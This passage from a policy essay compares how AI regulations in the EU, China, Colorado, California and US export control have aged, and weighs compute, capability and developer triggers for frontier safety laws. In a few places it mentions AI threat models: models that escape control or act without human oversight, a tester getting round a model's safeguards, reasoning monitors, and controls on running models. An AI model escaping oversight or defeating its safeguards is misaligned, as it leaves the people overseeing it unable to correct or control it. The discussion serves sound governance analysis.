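The same regulation also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. For these bans, the preamble does cite "technological and societal developments" since 2024, in particular the spread of "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs.

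An app called DeepNude was already making fake nudes from photographs of women in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal. The 2024 Act required people to label deepfakes but did not ban tools like DeepNude. Many more people could make such images once general image generators could do what had previously taken a special program. A careful drafter could have foreseen the harm, though probably not its scale.

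The bans name no method of making images. A provider breaks the law if it intends a system for this purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Their adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so new safeguards can count without an amendment. But developers of openly downloadable models, which others can modify, will find it harder to know which safeguards are enough.

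A list of techniques has also returned to the Act. Under the new Annex XIV, bodies that check high-risk systems must state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. The list includes expert systems, machine learning on text or images, generative AI, and "other emerging AI technologies", such as AI agents. The Commission can change the list by delegated act.

If this list becomes outdated, it can do much less damage than the one in the 2021 proposal. An inspection body may hold the wrong code until the Commission adds a better one, but the entry for emerging technologies covers the gap. The systems that body inspects remain subject to the Act, because the definition of AI does not depend on the list.

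### China's sequence of narrow rules

China's regulators have written a separate rule for each kind of AI service, usually soon after it became a public concern. The main drafter is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

| Subject | Draft published | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
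| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Human-like chatbots | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

The synthetic media rules show how quickly a narrow rule can become outdated. The CAC and two ministries issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They covered programs that generate text and answer questions, but dealt mainly with labelling, users who post fakes, and the firms that supply the tools. Three months after the rules took effect, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, including duties on how companies train their models.

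That draft required both training data and generated content to be accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Users had to register under their real identities, and the rules appeared to apply even to companies still developing a product.

The CAC and six other agencies, including the economic planning and technology ministries, issued the final version in July 2023. Companies now had to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data and output. The final version dropped the three-month deadline and the duty to collect users' identities, and it exempted research and internal company use as long as nobody offered the service to the Chinese public. It kept the requirement that content uphold "core socialist values". These changes took three months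 and corrected the worst mismatches with the technology before the rules took effect. The EU's legislators had a similar chance over a longer period.

The chatbot rules followed a similar course. *China's new AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the earlier measures focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on AI agents or software that behaves like a person. Officials worried that companion apps could make people emotionally dependent, especially children and older adults. The CAC consulted on a draft for a month, and the new rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

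China requires companies to assess the safety of AI companion and emotional interaction services before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, one based on users stays meaningful as training becomes more efficient. It measures how many people a service could harm, but not how severe the harm could be.

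### Is quick succession a strategy?

Officials who write a narrow rule and expect to write another soon avoid much of the guesswork in drafting. They can regulate existing services without having to find wording that will suit machines nobody has built. Under this approach, a rule that misses the next product has not failed if the next rule arrives in time.

Chinese officials have mostly added rules and left the older ones in force. A company with a companion app may have to comply with the measures on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots, each of which has its own definitions. Large companies can employ people to keep track of these rules, but small ones may struggle.

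The rules did not always follow quickly, either. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in China in 2014, and it gained a huge following. The rules on such services came twelve years later. Language models have since made these companions far more convincing, so the earlier ones may not have needed special rules. But the case shows that even regulators who write rules quickly must first decide that something is a problem.

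The strategy also depends on the political system. The CAC works under broad laws on cybersecurity and data, so it can issue a measure without a vote in the legislature. It usually accepts comments for about a month, and a company has little chance of getting a court to strike a measure down. American agencies often take years to finish a rule. A democracy could copy part of the method by giving a regulator a broad mandate and short deadlines, but there would be less debate before each rule, and companies could still sue.

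A fast legal process does not help if officials disagree about the aim, as they did over the American encryption limits. The softening of the generative AI rules suggests that Chinese ministries have disagreed too, but they settled the matter in months. The dates show only that the CAC writes rules quickly. It is harder to judge from outside whether those rules protect users, because the same agency writes them, enforces them and decides what to publish about the results.

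### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also required the businesses to assess the systems' effects. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June.

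In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law, according to LawFuel. Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

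Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It drops the duty of care and required assessments, and focuses on telling people when such tools are involved and explaining the result. Developers are responsible only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

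No change in technology made the 2024 law unworkable. Its scope depended on the kind of decision, so it applied equally to a simple scoring formula and a chatbot. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, attributes the rewrite to years of negotiation with companies that feared high costs and might have avoided doing business in the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the replacement to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, under which a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so. That duty has outlasted paper files because it depends on the refusal, not on how the lender reached it.

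### California's bot law

California's bot-disclosure law took effect in July 2019. Legislators were thinking of the automated accounts that spread political messages on social media around the 2016 election. The law forbids using a bot to deceive a Californian about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Telling people clearly that they are dealing with a bot is a defence.

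The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". The definition doesn't specify a programming method, so it fits an account run by a language model as well as it fits the crude programs of 2016. It fits less well when a person posts AI-written messages from their own account, because the person is doing the posting.

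The law's narrow purpose proved a bigger limit. It covers attempts to influence sales and votes, but a companion chatbot may cause harm without influencing either, for example when a lonely teenager comes to rely on it. Users also know in principle that the chatbot is a program, so there may be no deception to punish. California passed a separate law for companion chatbots in 2025. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The older law still serves its original purpose, so it is incomplete but not obsolete. The legislature dealt with the new problem much as China's regulators did, by adding a narrow rule.

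### An old power and two new models

In June 2026 the US government used a general power not written for AI models. President Trump had just signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine advanced models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

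The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it was probably the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Those regulations cover "technology" in general, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

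How well this power fits an AI model depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest case, but they never leave the company's servers when a customer uses the model online. Controlling them would therefore affect only foreign employees. The government could also argue that some answers, such as instructions that help someone build a cyberweapon, are controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work.

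The case for applying export rules is weakest when someone only uses a model remotely. The rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which members would have had less reason to do if they thought existing law already covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the Bureau has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The Bureau could in principle have put the models on its control list, but the planned entry for model weights had been dropped along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

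The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and other public models could find. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and the models were back on 1 July. The quick reversal fits either account, since Anthropic may have fixed a real danger or the government may have overreacted.

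The episode shows the main advantage of a broad, older legal power. No American statute lets the government stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and passing one would have taken months at best. If Sacks was right about the danger, export law was the only tool that could work within a day. A rule that named particular techniques or products could not have done this.

Critics objected mostly to how the government used the power. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, objects that the government acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and after customers had begun to rely on the models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the order the mandatory approval system that the President had just disclaimed, with less process. It also notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain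 risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history made it hard to tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment, and the letter contained no standard for checking.

Some of the critics want the government to have a similar power, but under a proper law. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure.

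Congress has not done so. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the June order had made the arrangement voluntary "in name only", because companies now knew what could happen if they declined. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether its criteria suited the models that companies were releasing.

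## Which drafting choices suit AI safety rules?

In June 2026 the American government took two AI models off the market, probably using an export law written for other purposes. Anyone drafting an AI safety statute has to decide what makes a model or company subject to its rules, what those rules require, who can change them later and whether they expire.

### What brings a company under the rule

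Most of the first AI safety laws apply above a certain amount of training compute. These thresholds become outdated quickly and are hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list cases a legal definition would have to settle. Developers use one model to write training material for another, and a law could count that computing or ignore it. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so some computing is repeated. If models begin to learn continuously while customers use them, all the computing that runs them might count as training.

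The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generated training material or crashed runs. If other states counted differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

The best argument for basing rules on compute is still that developers know it in advance. Bommasani and colleagues add that a duty to choose training data carefully can hardly depend on a fact the developer learns only after release.

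Rules triggered by a model's tested capabilities target the danger more directly. American law on children's products takes this approach by limiting lead, which laboratories can measure, to 100 parts per million. Laboratories cannot yet measure as reliably whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also think this trigger would discourage companies from looking for dangers, because finding one would bring them under the law. The public relies on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A government institute could run the tests itself, but it would have to test every model that might qualify.

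A rule can also depend on what people use the system for. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite as a warning HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Narrower use-based duties, such as a lender's duty to tell people when a credit report counted against them, have lasted well. But use-based rules do little about the dangers that safety laws mainly address, because a customer cannot detect or correct a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

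Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to this year. They expect this threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Regulating the developer would also cover dangers that don't come from the model itself, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. The law would not have to define when an altered model becomes a new one, because the company would report on all its systems at regular intervals and before any major decision.

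In banking, size determines how closely regulators watch a firm, but a threshold set in dollars can move for political reasons. In 2010 Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion in assets, when it collapsed in March 2023.

A company might split itself up to stay under an AI spending threshold. Regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and California already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Small developers are a more serious problem. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size, because some leading AI companies have few employees and some huge companies are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending meets that objection, but not their other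 one, that a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their threshold would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they have no good answer for the developers it would miss.

American states have moved part of the way towards this approach. New York's legislature passed a law that identified the main developers by their spending on computing, but the governor had the test changed to $500 million in revenue before the law took effect, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). California combines compute and revenue, but its law gives up one advantage of regulating the company because its main duties cover only a large developer's models above 10^26 operations. The law encourages these developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, but doesn't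 require it. Its whistleblower protection is wider, covering employees who report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

### What the rule demands

A duty can name a technique, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which Ansari includes among the ways to check models in use. An inspector could easily see whether a company did this, and a small company would know what to buy or build. But the duty would work only while models reason in text that people can read. If developers moved to models that reason in some other way, they would have to ask for exemptions, as TerraPower did from an analysis that made no sense for its sodium-cooled reactor.

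A duty can instead demand a result. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. No new training method could make that wording obsolete. But there is no agreement yet on what reasonable care means for a danger that has not happened, so a company would learn the standard from a court after a disaster.

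The three states that have passed frontier safety laws require developers to follow a safety process. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making an important change, publish the new version and a justification.

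New York also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois borrowed many of its duties from California and New York. An earlier text of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, repeats much of California's list word for word. Its framework duty starts in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

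This kind of duty becomes obsolete slowly because the company must keep rewriting the technical part. Critics object that the company then sets its own standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) confirms that the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently comply by writing that it uses no outside testers. It could also weaken its framework, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

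The penalty may even encourage companies to make vague promises. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaches its own safety framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. The effect is probably small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The original bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the problem is already visible. Its report *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped some of their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. Those promises were voluntary for most of that time, because California's duty to follow a framework began only in January 2026. ARI's evidence is therefore more useful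 for showing why a legal duty was needed than for judging how well the present one works. It does show that companies weaken their frameworks, which California still allows.

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits by independent outsiders, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's bill had included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises, but needs an outside standard to judge whether those promises were good enough. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for every published framework. Someone would have to write those standards and keep them current, which the EU's standards bodies have struggled to do for high-risk AI.

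### Who can change it

California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in its law and gets yearly advice from the Department of Technology. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as a power to implement the act. Such a power normally lets an office fill in details, but not replace a number fixed by the statute.

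The record of older rules only weakly supports relying on an agency to keep AI safety rules current. The State Department could change the 40-bit encryption limit at any time but did not want to, and the European Commission has not changed its AI threshold despite a duty to keep it current. How a rule works when nobody updates it therefore matters as much as who can update it. Without updates, a compute threshold covers more ordinary models every year, and a spending threshold slowly covers more companies. A framework duty keeps working because the law requires the company to revise its own framework.

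California's law has one small provision that does not rely on anyone remembering to check it. The state's emergency office can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal system later becomes less strict than the state's.

A federal statute could make AI safety rules harder to update. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026). One national rule would spare companies from tracking several state ones. But if Congress copied the states' numbers into the statute, only Congress could correct them, and it has left the 180-day e-mail rule in place for forty years.

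### Whether it expires

California's safety law has no end date. The companies it restricts would benefit if it lapsed, so an end date is better suited to a power that the government would want to keep. If Congress gave officials the power to stop the release of a model, an end date would require them to return to Congress and justify how they had used it, as they have had to do with the surveillance power in Section 702.

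A drafter could also keep the duty and let only the exemption expire. A law might cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations but exempt those below 10^26 for two years at a time. If legislators did nothing, the law would cover more models, so the companies would have a reason to press for a timely review. The American ban on bypassing digital locks works roughly like this, since its exemptions end every three years unless someone renews them. But legislators could use the deadline to win something unrelated, and the delay would hurt small developers.

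### One duty in three forms

Most triggers stand in for something that lawmakers cannot observe directly. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies on such a stand-in and fails. Suppose a legislature wants developers to test AI for dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon. A drafter could write the duty in any of these ways:

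- **Compute:** Before release, a developer must test for dangerous capabilities any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- **Capability:** Before release, a developer must test for dangerous capabilities any model that passes the regulator's screening examination in biology and hacking.
- **Developer:** Before release, a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI must test all its AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

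The screening examination exists so that a company does not have to test a model for dangerous capabilities to find out whether it must test the model.

| Change in technology | Compute form | Capability form | Developer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning at inference | Misses it | Catches it if the examination allows enough reasoning | Covers the company, but may not require a new test |
| Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Misses it | Catches it if the developer takes the examination | Catches large companies' models only |
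| Many agents working together | Misses it if each model is small | Misses it if each model takes the examination alone | Catches the company's own teams of agents |

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and, a year after release, lets customers pay for it to reason a hundred times longer, so that it can solve problems it used to fail. The compute form never applies, because the training total has not changed. The capability form works only if the examiners gave the model as much reasoning as any customer could later buy, which could make the examination very expensive. The developer form covers the company, but the duty applies "before release" and the company has released nothing new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular reports would fix that. The developer form would not reach a small firm that downloaded an open model and ran it for longer on rented chips.

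The next case is a team that trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The Stanford team's s1 is far below any compute threshold, even counting the original model's training. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024 that outdid many larger ones at coding. The developer form would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI spends enough, but it would miss s1. Only the capability form covers both on paper. In practice, a regulator would have to know that the university team existed and persuade it to take the examination. Bommasani and colleagues describe a New York City law on hiring software that let employers decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few of them published the audits it required.

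Finally, a company divides a task among a hundred copies of a small model, each handling one step. Copying a model adds nothing to its training compute, so the compute form does not cover the group. Each copy might fail the screening examination even though the group could do the dangerous task. The developer form does better because it covers "systems", which can include a team of agents. But it fails when a customer builds the team from three companies' models, because no developer then sees the whole team.

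Changing a few words would repair some of these failures. The developer form could require tests at regular intervals and before any large increase in reasoning, and the capability form could examine systems as people use them. Joining the forms with "or", so that meeting any one of them triggers the law, would close more gaps. The EU does something similar by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. But a small developer could then no longer tell in advance whether the law covered it.

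A duty to test, however it is worded, does not solve the problem of an unknown team with a cheap model. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, and watch for dangerous use. Ansari found that the technology needed for 15 of 20 ways to monitor or control running models is already in commercial use. But he rated none of these methods adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own computers.

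### Where the comparison with older rules is weak

AI changes faster than most of the technologies in the older cases. Processor speeds doubled about every eighteen months in the 1990s, while the training compute of leading models now doubles about every five months. In this history, the completed repairs to outdated rules took just under seven years on average. At the present rate, which may well not last, training compute would grow almost 80,000-fold in that time. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

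Fast technological change can also lead officials to fix a rule sooner, because it makes the rule's failure obvious earlier. American officials replaced the data-transfer test for AI chips within a year of seeing Nvidia design around it. The old rules that took longest to fix had failed in ways that officials could ignore.

AI safety rules could also cover far fewer parties than the drone rules, which apply to hundreds of thousands of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the AI frontier in 2025. A regulator could know each of those firms and would not need one rule to fit thousands of strangers, which makes broad duties more practical than they were for drone pilots or software exporters. But having so few firms also gives each one more influence over the rules, and the advantage would shrink if dangerous abilities became cheap enough for small teams.

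The comparison is weakest for harm that nobody can undo. When the 1986 e-mail law failed, courts could still protect the next person's messages. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He judged four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes training a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. The files of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

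Encryption is the nearest precedent for AI, since nobody could recall a program once volunteers had copied it abroad. But most people turned out to want strong encryption. For a model that could help kill thousands, it matters more that the rule was strict enough before the harm than how long rules take to fix on average.

### Rival lessons

Dickinson thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and that early statutes tend to protect established companies, which help to write them. AI companies have tried to influence legislation: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for a federal law, and Anthropic supported California's bill. Legislators narrowed that bill to answer its opponents, including several technology trade groups, by cutting the fines and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The companies shaped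 the law, as Dickinson would predict, but it spares small rivals most of the burden. Dickinson would rely on lawsuits, an approach that is hardest to defend for harms that nobody could repair or pay for.

Bommasani and colleagues, whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after his veto, favour rules that officials update as they gather evidence. They would first require published safety practices, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents. The definition of an incident would start narrow and widen as reports came in. They cite California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of information. They would also let officials replace a measure such as training compute. This approach addresses what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work and late action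 can leave people exposed. But it depends on somebody using the evidence, and the unchanged European threshold shows that officials may not. ARI wants minimum standards now because information doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on it.

Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion to Dickinson. He wants governments to take steps soon that would let them halt AI development later, though he does not ask for a halt today. The international regime he considers would ban training above a compute limit, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries inspect one another.

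A compute limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, so Barnett's regime would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. None of the older rules tried to keep a numerical limit effective by slowing the research that would make it obsolete. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to a successful early limit. Governments signed it before the evidence on the ozone hole was strong, and tightened it afterwards. But inspectors can detect CFCs in the air, whereas a few researchers with a better training method leave no such trace. Barnett admits that limits on research would be hard to enforce, and that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the chance to impose them.
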